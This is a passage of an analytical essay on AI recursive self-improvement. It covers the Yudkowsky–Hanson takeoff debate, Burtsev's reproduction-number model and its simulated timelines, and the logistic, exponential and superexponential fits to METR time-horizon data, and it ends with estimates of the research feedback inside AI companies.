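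Yudkowsky uses the Chicago reactor of 1942 to illustrate AI that improves AI, and describes how Fermi reached the threshold. Fermi drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in six-inch steps. After each step the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off, because each neutron led to fewer than one new neutron on average. If that average is 0.9, a single neutron starts a chain of 10 in total, and if it is 0.99, a chain of 100. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that the count would keep climbing. Anyone who knew only the earlier steps would have expected it to level off again.

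*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, stresses that Fermi's safety margin was narrow. If he had raised the multiplication factor by about another 0.65 percent, the reaction would no longer have depended on the delayed neutrons that kept it manageable. Fermi knew this because he had worked out the rules of the reaction beforehand, and the supplement argues that nobody understands AI nearly as well.

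In the pile, the position of the rod set the multiplication factor and the neutrons barely affected it, whereas in AI research each improvement changes the conditions for the next one. An improvement may make AI more useful to researchers, but it also uses up an idea that nobody can discover again. Yudkowsky did not think that feedback alone would be enough for takeoff. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, part of his debate with Robin Hanson, he accepted that most AIs would not take off, and gave self-optimising compilers as an example of a loop that stalls.

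### Hanson's objection

In *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether one AI project could pull away from the rest of the world. Hanson agreed that world growth could become very fast, but he doubted that a small team could go from almost nothing to dominance within weeks, because most innovation consists of many small gains that leak out. A team may have thirty insights its rivals lack, but the rivals will have thirty others. Yudkowsky restated Hanson's objection by comparing AI projects to nuclear piles, none of which goes critical because each does only a small fraction of the world's thinking about AI. Hanson put the chance of a single hand-coded AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful below 1 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

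Hanson also drew on the three great past accelerations: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Each raised the growth rate but caused no immediate jump in the population that people could support, and each seems to have come mainly from better ways to spread innovations.

Yudkowsky replied that innovations do not always spread. Human ancestors kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements could not cross between species. China, by contrast, could grow faster than Australia by importing knowledge that already existed. He expected AI projects to resemble the first case because teams would be secretive and their designs too different to exchange parts. But open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing code, which made him take more seriously the possibility of a worldwide takeoff with no single leader.

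Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a later list of fifteen arguments by Hanson. One is that the high-level architecture of AI systems had made only a modest difference to their performance in sixty years of research. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader that the works Hanson cites are weaker than his summary of them. The transformer is evidence against the argument, because Gundlach and colleagues attribute a large saving in computing to it. But Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 and their competitors built on it, so the discovery leaked, as Hanson would have predicted.

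### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, replaces the comparison with equations. Capability, x, is the logarithm of how far the cost of a fixed set of tasks has fallen, so x rises by 0.69 when the cost halves. Four quantities describe the feedback:

- the recursive gain a, which is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of AI research
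- the share χ of this gain that survives the development pipeline of testing, training and deployment
- the frontier hardness σ, which is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises
- the delay τ before an improvement returns as greater research productivity.

The recursive reproduction number is

R = χa/σ

Suppose cutting the cost of the tasks by 1 percent could make research 2 percent more productive, so that a is 2. If a company realizes 60 percent of that gain, its research becomes 1.2 percent more productive. If the same step also makes the next improvements 1 percent harder to find, σ is 1 and R is 1.2. A company with the same AI that realized only 45 percent of the gain would have an R of 0.9.

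The surviving share χ does not measure how autonomous the AI is. It can be high even when people stay heavily involved, if they check and use the AI's ideas efficiently, and it is low in a fully automated workflow if most of the results fail their tests.

If χ, a and σ are constant and there is no delay, the model reduces to dA/dt = kA^p, where x is the logarithm of A and p = 1 + χa − σ. R is then above 1 exactly when p is above 1, which is the condition for hyperbolic growth. In the software loop with fully automated research, χa corresponds to λ and σ to β, so R equals the returns to research, r. Existing estimates of r do not settle which side of the threshold such a loop would be on.

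### Why more researchers do not move the threshold

Imagine two identical laboratories, and give one of them a single extra improvement. Without feedback, its lead shrinks, because it now faces harder problems than the other laboratory. With feedback, the improvement also makes it more productive, which tends to widen the lead. If ξ is the lead in capability and v is the pace at which both laboratories are advancing, then

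dξ/dt = −vσ·ξ(t) + vχa·ξ(t−τ)

The first term represents the growing difficulty and the second represents the delayed feedback. More money or more researchers raise v, which multiplies both terms. This makes the lead change faster, but whether it grows or shrinks still depends on whether χa is larger than σ.

Even above the threshold, a faster pace helps only up to a point. Take R = 1.2, σ = 1 and a delay of half a year. If the cost of the tasks falls to a third every year, the lead doubles in about 5.2 years. Research at ten times that pace cuts the doubling time to 2.2 years. However fast the research, the lead cannot grow faster than

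ln(R)/τ = ln(1.2)/0.5 = 0.36 per year

which is a doubling in about 1.9 years. To go beyond this limit, a company has to shorten the delay or raise R. The same formula gives the long-run growth of log A in the delayed model of Li and colleagues.

Spending changes the pace without moving the threshold only if the model treats money as an outside input. In the model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, AI raises output and output funds more chips, so spending is part of the feedback. Burtsev notes that extra computing power can strengthen the recursive gain or let more of it survive. A real AI company uses revenue from one model to help pay for the next, so its spending probably moves the threshold too.

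### From 72 years to less than six months

Burtsev simulates how different strengths of feedback would affect progress on a rescaled measure of capability, x, which is 0 today and 1 at the frontier, the limit of the present research paradigm. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across economically or scientifically relevant tasks, is at 0.5, and superintelligence is at 0.8. The scenarios differ only in the recursive gain a. In all of them, the surviving share χ starts at one half and rises towards 1, the delay is half a year, and σ is 2/(1−x).

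| Recursive gain a | R at the start | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

No one has measured the recursive gain, so the values of a are assumptions, which Burtsev picked to produce different kinds of behaviour. The table shows what would follow from each strength of feedback, but not which strength is more likely.

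The 72-year interval without feedback in the top row also depends on assumptions. It would be only 32 years if superintelligence were set at 0.7 instead of 0.8. Burtsev also dates AGI without feedback to 2050 to match expert surveys, but those experts presumably expected AI to help with research.

Feedback shortens the time from AGI to superintelligence much more than the time to AGI, because its effects accumulate. The strongest feedback brings AGI forward by 19.5 years and superintelligence by 91. Even the weak feedback in the second row, where R never rises above 0.18, brings superintelligence forward by 22 years.

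In the two fastest scenarios, R is above 1 from the first day, so they show what happens if AI research has already passed the threshold. R rises past 1 only in the scenario with a = 3, when x is about 0.1. It peaks at 1.06 and drops below 1 again when x is about 0.3, well before AGI. A slightly smaller a would have kept R just below 1 throughout and produced almost the same dates.

### How rising difficulty ends the episode

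In these scenarios σ is 2 at the start, 4 at AGI and 10 at superintelligence, and it grows without limit as x approaches the frontier. Since χ cannot exceed 1 and a is constant, R must eventually fall below 1. Progress then continues and the capability already gained remains, but new leads shrink instead of growing.

A limit on growth is little comfort if the frontier is far away. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* compares the hope that a limit will make AI safe to the claim that a bullet can't pierce skin because its speed is finite. In Burtsev's fastest scenario, R stays above 1 until x reaches about 0.87, which is beyond superintelligence.

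The frontier can also move. Suppose that in the scenario with a = 3, a new kind of architecture raises the frontier from 1 to 1.5 just as AI reaches the AGI level. R would jump from 0.75 to 1.5, and a second episode of amplification would begin. There could be several such episodes, each ending when researchers use up the opportunities of one paradigm.

A shortage of chips or electricity, by contrast, limits what companies can deploy without necessarily changing R. As an illustration, Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and that the supply grows by about 28 percent a year. If the supply is twice what AGI needs when the software reaches that level, the interval between AGI and superintelligence in the a = 3 scenario grows from about 12 years to nearly 16. If it is eight times as much, the shortage doesn't lengthen the interval. The assumed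 28 percent growth is cautious, since training budgets have recently grown about fourfold a year.

### Laboratories that cross the threshold together

Laboratories hire each other's staff, read each other's papers and use each other's software. Burtsev therefore gives each laboratory its own reproduction number and adds numbers that measure how much an improvement at one laboratory raises research productivity at another. The reproduction number of the whole network is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these numbers, which is roughly the factor by which gains multiply in each round after they have circulated for a while.

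Two laboratories that each have a reproduction number of 0.7 cannot sustain amplification separately. If each improvement leads to 0.7 further improvements at the laboratory that made it and 0.4 at the other, the network's reproduction number is 1.1. If only one laboratory publishes its results, the number stays at 0.7, however useful those results are to the other.

The leaks in Hanson's objection make it hard for one laboratory to pull far ahead, but they can also carry all laboratories over a threshold that none could cross alone. Yudkowsky described such a case in 2013, a worldwide takeoff in which no single part of the AI economy could take off by itself.

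Burtsev simulates three networks, starting from the a = 3 scenario. In the closed network, the leading laboratory is exactly at the threshold, two others are below it, and they share little with each other. In the open network, all three laboratories are below the threshold but share a lot. The third network represents global competition. Each rival bloc is below 1, but transfers between the leading blocs bring the network to about 1.15.

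| Network | Research effort | Delay (years) | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 16.5 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 12.6 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 13.4 | 4.4 |

Global competition reaches AGI first, partly because it has the greatest effort, while the open ecosystem reaches superintelligence first with a third less effort. Effort, delay and transfers all differ between the rows, and Burtsev chose every value for illustration. The table therefore cannot show how much of the difference comes from openness, and it only weakly supports limiting the exchange of research.

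The network equations also leave out overlap between laboratories' research. In them, an improvement at one laboratory speeds up research at another without making the other's remaining problems harder. If both are looking for the same algorithms, though, a discovery by one leaves less for the other to find, so the network's true reproduction number would be lower than the calculated one.

### Is it a phase transition?

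Phase transitions can be abrupt or gradual. Water's density changes abruptly at its boiling point, while an iron magnet weakens steadily as it heats up and loses the last of its magnetism at about 770 °C. The threshold, which Burtsev calls a "stability transition", is more like the change in the magnet.

In the example with a half-year delay and costs falling to a third each year, a laboratory's lead shrinks by about 7 percent a year if R is 0.9 and grows by about 7 percent a year if R is 1.1. The lead's long-run trend switches from shrinking to growing at R = 1, but no measure of capability jumps there, so someone looking for early warning only in the pace of progress could easily miss the crossing.

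A reactor's power grows much faster past a second threshold, where the chain reaction can sustain itself without the delayed neutrons. AI research could have a similar threshold, because changes to a model's scaffold take effect much sooner than a new training run. At R = 1.2 and very high throughput, a lead doubles every 3.8 cycles, which is 1.9 years with half-year cycles but less than four weeks with weekly ones. Progress could therefore speed up sharply if the quick improvements became self-amplifying on their own. Burtsev's basic model cannot represent this second threshold because it has a single delay. If Ord is right that quick improvements soon run out when nothing else changes, the fast stage would be short.

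A jump in capability does not require a threshold either, since one large discovery or a sudden increase in computing power could produce it while R stayed below 1.

The effects on society may follow a different timetable. Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds a very powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that will already transform the world. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano expects world output to double within four years before it first doubles within one, though he puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. If he is right, much of the economic upheaval could come before AI research crosses its threshold. A chip shortage could instead delay the upheaval until long after that.

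Investment alone can produce something that looks like a phase change. In a comment on Muehlhauser's page, the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall recalls that almost no money went into aviation before 1910. Once people saw that aeroplanes worked, money and talent poured in, and by the end of the 1920s Pan American was flying scheduled international routes. Hall thought in 2016 that something similar was beginning in AI. Such a surge raises the pace v and could bend every graph of AI progress upwards, even if each improvement in AI still helped the next one less than the growing difficulty of research hindered it.

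## Logistic, exponential and faster curves fitted to AI capability data

The best-known record of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a stated success rate. For the best public models, it rose from a few minutes in early 2023 to about a working week in late 2026. Forecasters have fitted logistic, exponential and hyperbolic curves to parts of this record. Their forecasts range from an early plateau to an infinite horizon before 2030.

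### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length t is the average time of the people who succeed, or an expert's estimate if nobody has done it. AI models then attempt each task several times, and for each model METR fits the formula

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5, which tdo (2025) quotes in *tdko's Shortform*, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. They imply a β of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 a 78 percent chance of success on a half-hour task and a 26 percent chance on an eight-hour one. The formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, but it does not determine how h changes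 over time.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on a single task can be very different. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

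*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The table shows some of the results and a later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

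| Model | Release | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

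The doubling time is 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

By early 2026 there were few tasks left in METR's test suite that the best models failed. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on just five of those, and none was longer than 30 hours. In a note that March, METR (2026) showed that excluding the tasks it had made public lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven. Since May 2026 METR has marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

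The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. METR's harder tasks may have gone to stronger professionals, which could affect the doubling time as well as the horizons, but this has not been tested.

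In November 2026, METR researchers updated their measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. Models did much worse where success required judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful.

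### A logistic fit with its midpoint in the past

METR had argued that the horizon showed no sign of slowing. Ge, Bastani and Bastani disputed this in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (9 February 2026), using METR's own estimates for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). They fitted a logistic curve to the horizon by release date. Its inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

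The best models of June 2025 had horizons of about 100 minutes in this data. Since the midpoint is half the ceiling, the fit implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes.

The fitting method helps explain why the ceiling is so low. Ge and colleagues minimized the squared error of the horizon in minutes, whereas METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon. A curve that predicts double the actual horizon is off by about 5 minutes for GPT-4 but by almost three hours for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which makes the squared error about a thousand times as large. The last few models therefore largely determine the curve, and their horizons had risen roughly linearly over a few months.

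Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with an explanation for the slowdown. It separates a language model's base ability from its reasoning, which companies have trained explicitly since OpenAI's o1:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning each follow their own logistic curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. The fit puts the midpoint of base ability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. In this account, base ability slowed because larger training runs became too expensive, while reasoning kept the total rising. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, unless another breakthrough sustains growth.

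The single logistic curve was off by about 5 minutes for a typical AI model, the base-and-reasoning model by 14 minutes, and METR's exponential by 18. These are in-sample errors, meaning Ge and colleagues tested each curve on the same points they had used to fit it. A curve with more adjustable constants will usually do better on such a test even if it forecasts worse. They acknowledged this, and also that comparing curves fitted by different methods is unfair. They said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. The version for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, has a firmer title, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially".

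### How later models compared with the curve

The 15 models in the fit do not include the next leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added to its record in December 2025, before the paper came out. METR estimated that model's horizon at 289 minutes on the original tasks, above the implied ceiling of 200 minutes, but the estimate's interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes did not rule out that ceiling.

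Eleven days after the paper's date, METR published its time horizon estimate for Opus 4.6. METR's larger task suite had raised the estimated horizons of some models, including GPT-5's by 55 percent. Raising the paper's ceiling by the same percentage gives about 5 hours. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, or 7 hours on the private tasks alone. The horizon of a working week reported in November is about eight times the adjusted ceiling.

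The base-and-reasoning model is harder to reject because it allowed for fast growth until mid-2026. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from Codex Max's 173 minutes, it would have reached about six and a half hours in July 2026. Reasoning would then have been about halfway to its limit, so the horizon could have roughly doubled again, to around 13 hours, a third of a working week. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks in between, but growth had to slow in the second half of 2026 for the model to hold, and a doubling time of 3.6 months is no slower than before.

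METR's long-run exponential was also too low. In January 2026 Cotra calculated that it implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her own forecast to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. The best model reached about 12 hours within weeks and seems to have reached about 40 by November.

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander used the episode to criticize how people apply the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. He agrees that no process can grow forever, but objects to assuming that growth will start to slow just when somebody analyses the data. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off in countries where they then kept falling. Official energy forecasters, year after year, wrongly expected the growth of solar power to level off.

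Alexander proposes using Lindy's law for a process that nobody understands. Under this rule of thumb, a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has run for T years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is T/(T+s). Counting from 2019, AI's rapid improvement had lasted seven years, so the rule gives a 22 percent chance that it ends within the next two.

That number depends heavily on what counts as the trend. In May 2026, reasoning models were only about 20 months old. If the trend is the faster growth that began with them, the same formula gives a 55 percent chance that it ends within two years. Lindy's law is a reasonable argument against confident predictions of an immediate plateau, but it is weak evidence that the recent pace will last several more years.

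### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Suppose the horizon starts at 6 minutes and initially doubles every four months. The table compares two logistic curves whose ceilings differ by a factor of 100.

| Time since start | Ceiling of 100 hours | Ceiling of 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47.7 minutes | 48.0 minutes |
| 2 years | 6.0 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 3 years | 34 hours | 51 hours |
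| 4 years | 80 hours | 394 hours |
| 5 years | 97 hours | 2,468 hours |

After two years the curves differ by 6 percent. METR's uncertainty interval for Opus 4.5, which had a similar horizon, ran from about half to more than twice the central estimate. Even after three years, when the lower curve is a third of the way to its ceiling, the gap is smaller than the uncertainty in a single measurement. Measuring a long series of models would reduce that uncertainty somewhat, but errors in the task lengths affect many models at once and do not average out.

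METR makes the same point about its own data, noting that small differences lead to "wildly different asymptotes" when only the left side of a logistic curve is available. A logistic curve with a high enough ceiling fits the data as well as the exponential does, so METR goes too far when it also calls the logistic a poor fit because growth has not slowed. The data are evidence against low ceilings, such as 200 minutes, but provide almost no evidence for or against high ones.

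### How successive S-curves can look exponential

Alexander gives the airspeed record as an example of a trend that did flatten. It rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets. Each generation improved until it neared its limits, and a better one then replaced it, except for the last. That one reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and nobody has found it worth paying for a successor.

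A series of S-curves can produce steady exponential growth if their effects multiply. Suppose a new technique arrives every year and, over its own S-curve, makes the horizon eight times as long. Three techniques then give a 512-fold rise in three years, which averages to a doubling every four months. If the fourth technique never arrives, growth stops, with no sign of this in the first three years of data. If techniques arrive increasingly often, or each has a larger effect than the last, growth is faster than exponential even without any feedback from AI to research.

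Ge and colleagues prove a related theorem about a product of k logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints. Before the first midpoint, all k factors are growing, so the product grows k times as fast as any one of them. About one factor stops growing at each midpoint. With four factors, the growth rate falls in steps from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. Growth slows gradually, rather than staying exponential and ending suddenly, because all the technologies in the theorem are improving from the beginning. The trend stays steady only if some techniques start late, as reasoning did.

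So the horizon's long exponential growth is compatible with the mechanism that Ge and colleagues describe, even though their dates were wrong. That growth cannot be used to estimate the chance of another breakthrough as large as reasoning, a question they leave to people who know the field.

### The superexponential curve in AI 2027

The opposite error is to infer a finite-time blowup from a few years of fast growth. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, came with a forecast of when AI would be able to do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One of the forecast's methods extrapolates METR's time horizon at 80 percent success. The forecasters gave about 40 percent probability to exponential growth and another 40 percent to a superexponential curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last.

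With their central values, the horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months. The doublings then take 4.5, 4.05, 3.6 months and so on, which add up to

4.5/0.1 = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The growth is hyperbolic, with a loop exponent p of 1.15 that comes from an assumption about doubling times, not from a model of research. An infinite horizon is not absurd in itself, since it only requires perfect reliability, but the date of the blowup is questionable because it depends only on the first doubling time and the assumption that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last.

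A computational physicist who went through the forecast's code in 2025 made it a central objection that the curve would become infinite on the same day even if the starting horizon were a nanosecond. When another reader changed the starting horizon in the full simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for the superhuman coder was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

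The required horizon hardly matters either. One forecaster put it at 1.5 months and another at 10 years, which is 80 times as long. On the superexponential curve, this difference delays the result by less than eight months, before the model adds any speed-up from AI's help with research. On an exponential with the same first doubling time, the delay would be more than two years.

The critic also found little support for the 10 percent figure. The forecasters argued that moving from week-long to year-long tasks requires fewer new skills than moving from hour-long to week-long ones, but they had no measurements of this. They also cited the faster doubling since 2024, which is equally consistent with a one-time change to a faster exponential. The original version of the model also fixed the figure at 10 percent, with no allowance for uncertainty, even though it was one of the model's most influential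 quantities.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) later estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost evenly elsewhere. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. On the first argument, the forecasters were right that some stretches of the scale are easier than others, but the easy stretch came early. METR's tasks are too short to show whether another easy stretch begins beyond a week.

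Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted part of the criticism. A revised model in June 2025 allowed the 10 percent to vary, and Lifland agreed to withdraw an argument about the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it. The forecasters can still argue that the curve only has to hold until AI reaches the required horizon, which comes before the blowup.

The forecast's accuracy so far depends on the version. The graph published with the scenario had a superexponential line that reached 4 hours by the end of 2025, as a commenter on tdo's post pointed out when GPT-5 scored 25 minutes. Opus 4.6 scored only a little over an hour in February 2026, so the line was about four times too high. The forecasters' central values, starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, give about 80 minutes for February 2026, which is much closer.

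This success is almost no evidence of acceleration, because an exponential from the same starting point, doubling every 4.5 months, gives 70 minutes. After two years the superexponential curve would reach 38 hours and the exponential 10, so only later data can distinguish them, as with logistic curves that have different ceilings.

Evidence outside METR's tasks is mixed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that the task lengths on the scenario's curve are more than 100 times those OpenAI and Google report from internal use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the speed-up of research at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario.

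### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

A fairer way to choose between curves is to hide the later data while fitting them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this with four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks
- the logarithm of METR's 50 percent horizon
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index from WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems.

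Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. (A straight line in the logarithm of the horizon is an exponential in the horizon itself.) It first fitted each curve to data from only the early AI models and measured the curve's error over the following six months. It then added one observation at a time, repeating the fit and the measurement until the data ran out. It also checked whether leaving out single observations or short stretches of data would change which curve ranked first.

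Three of the four measures accelerated rather than following a single straight line from 2023 onwards. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, perhaps because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, or because it has just a year of data from before reasoning models.

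This test is better evidence than an in-sample fit, and it supports a change of pace around late 2024. It does not favor a blowup over a one-off change, since several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines. The test also could not easily have detected a logistic slowdown, because none of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress may have been slower elsewhere, as METR's tests of judgment also suggest.

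The latest doubling time, 3.6 months (about 110 days), fits the pair of lines. It is between METR's January estimates of the doubling time since 2023 and since 2024. If each doubling had taken 10 percent less time than the last, the doubling time should have been well below both estimates by November.

### What a logistic forecast needs

Ge and colleagues agree with Alexander that a forecaster cannot tell from the shape of the curve alone when growth will slow, and has to know something about the process behind it. In an epidemic, the number of people who can still catch the disease sets the ceiling, and one can count them without using the case curve. For AI, a forecaster needs a similar estimate of the ceiling, K, from outside the capability data.

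Even a rough estimate would help a great deal. If the present horizon is h, the time left until the midpoint of a logistic curve is

(early doubling time) × log₂(K/h − 1)

With a doubling time of four months, a horizon of 6 hours and a ceiling K of 100 hours, the logistic curve's midpoint is 16 months away. A tenfold error in K moves that date by only about 13 months. Knowing K to within a factor of ten would therefore be enough for a useful forecast, but a forecaster who relied on the early curve to estimate K could be off by a factor of a hundred without noticing.

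Money is the easiest limit to estimate. If spending on the largest training runs grows fourfold a year and companies could eventually afford 100 times the present amount, that growth can last for about three years and four months. The same method works for electricity and data centre construction. But these are limits on AI's inputs, and estimating a limit on the horizon from them also requires knowing how much the horizon lengthens with each increase in computing and how far better algorithms can make up for a shortage. Data is a less certain limit, because researchers have kept finding new ways to generate it.

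A narrower limit applies to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind the recent gains in coding and mathematics. Companies have been moving a growing share of their computing to it. Once it takes up most of the computing budget, spending on it can grow no faster than the budget itself, so the horizon might return to a slower exponential well before it nears any ceiling.

For a benchmark scored in percent, the logistic curve's upper limit, K, is 100, and the curve is a natural way to forecast when models will get nearly every question right. The forecast applies only to the benchmark, because scores could flatten for lack of harder questions even while AI progress sped up.

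## Measurements of the feedback inside AI companies

A capability curve shows how fast AI is improving, but not how much of the improvement AI has caused. To find that out, we need to know how much each gain in capability speeds up the research behind the next one. Only AI companies have good data on this, and they publish little of it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) combines the public figures into a rough test of whether AI progress has become self-sustaining, meaning that it would accelerate even if human labour and chips stayed fixed.

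### Three links in the loop

Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

(returns to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The first factor, the returns to research (r in the earlier models), is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. The second is how much more research a company gets done when its AI becomes more capable. The third is how much more capable its AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient.

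The models of the software loop assumed that AI does all the research and that a 1 percent gain in efficiency supplies 1 percent more research labour. The second and third factors then multiply to 1, and the condition is that r is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues treat both factors as quantities to measure, so their condition also applies to a company where people still do much of the work. The product of all three factors has the same role as Burtsev's recursive reproduction number.

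They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One point is a small step, such as the gain from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8.

### Fifteen percent needed, nine percent estimated

Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They calculate the growth in research effort as an average of the growth in staff and computing, weighted by spending. They put the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, so a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the capability index, and a tripling adds about 7.

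There is almost no direct evidence about the remaining factor, so they calculate how large it would have to be for AI progress to be self-sustaining. It would have to be 1/6.5, or about 0.15, meaning that each extra point on the index makes research about 15 percent more productive.

For comparison, they look at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in an April 2026 survey Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Meeting the 15 percent threshold would have required about a tenfold gain.

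With 9 percent per point, the product of the three factors is about 0.56, so each gain leads to a smaller one.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

Every input to this calculation is weakly supported. The table varies one input at a time and holds the others fixed. The fourfold growth in effort and the halved response are illustrative, and the other values come from published estimates.

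| Changed input | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 42% | 9% | 0.21 |
| Research effort grows fourfold a year | 19% | 9% | 0.45 |
| Capability responds half as much to efficiency | 31% | 9% | 0.28 |
| AI makes staff 1.6 times as productive, not 4 | 15% | 3% | 0.19 |

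The figures for efficiency growth differ partly because the 1.5-fold figure is for the first stage of training in small models, while the tenfold figure covers the whole process of building a model. Only the tenfold figure puts the product above 1, and it is hard to reconcile with the 6.5. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and training compute fourfold, the index should rise by about 24 points a year, but Anthropic took more than a year to gain 16.

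Research effort may now be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If efficiency growth did not speed up to match, the returns to research would be lower. But no company has published how much it spends running AI for research.

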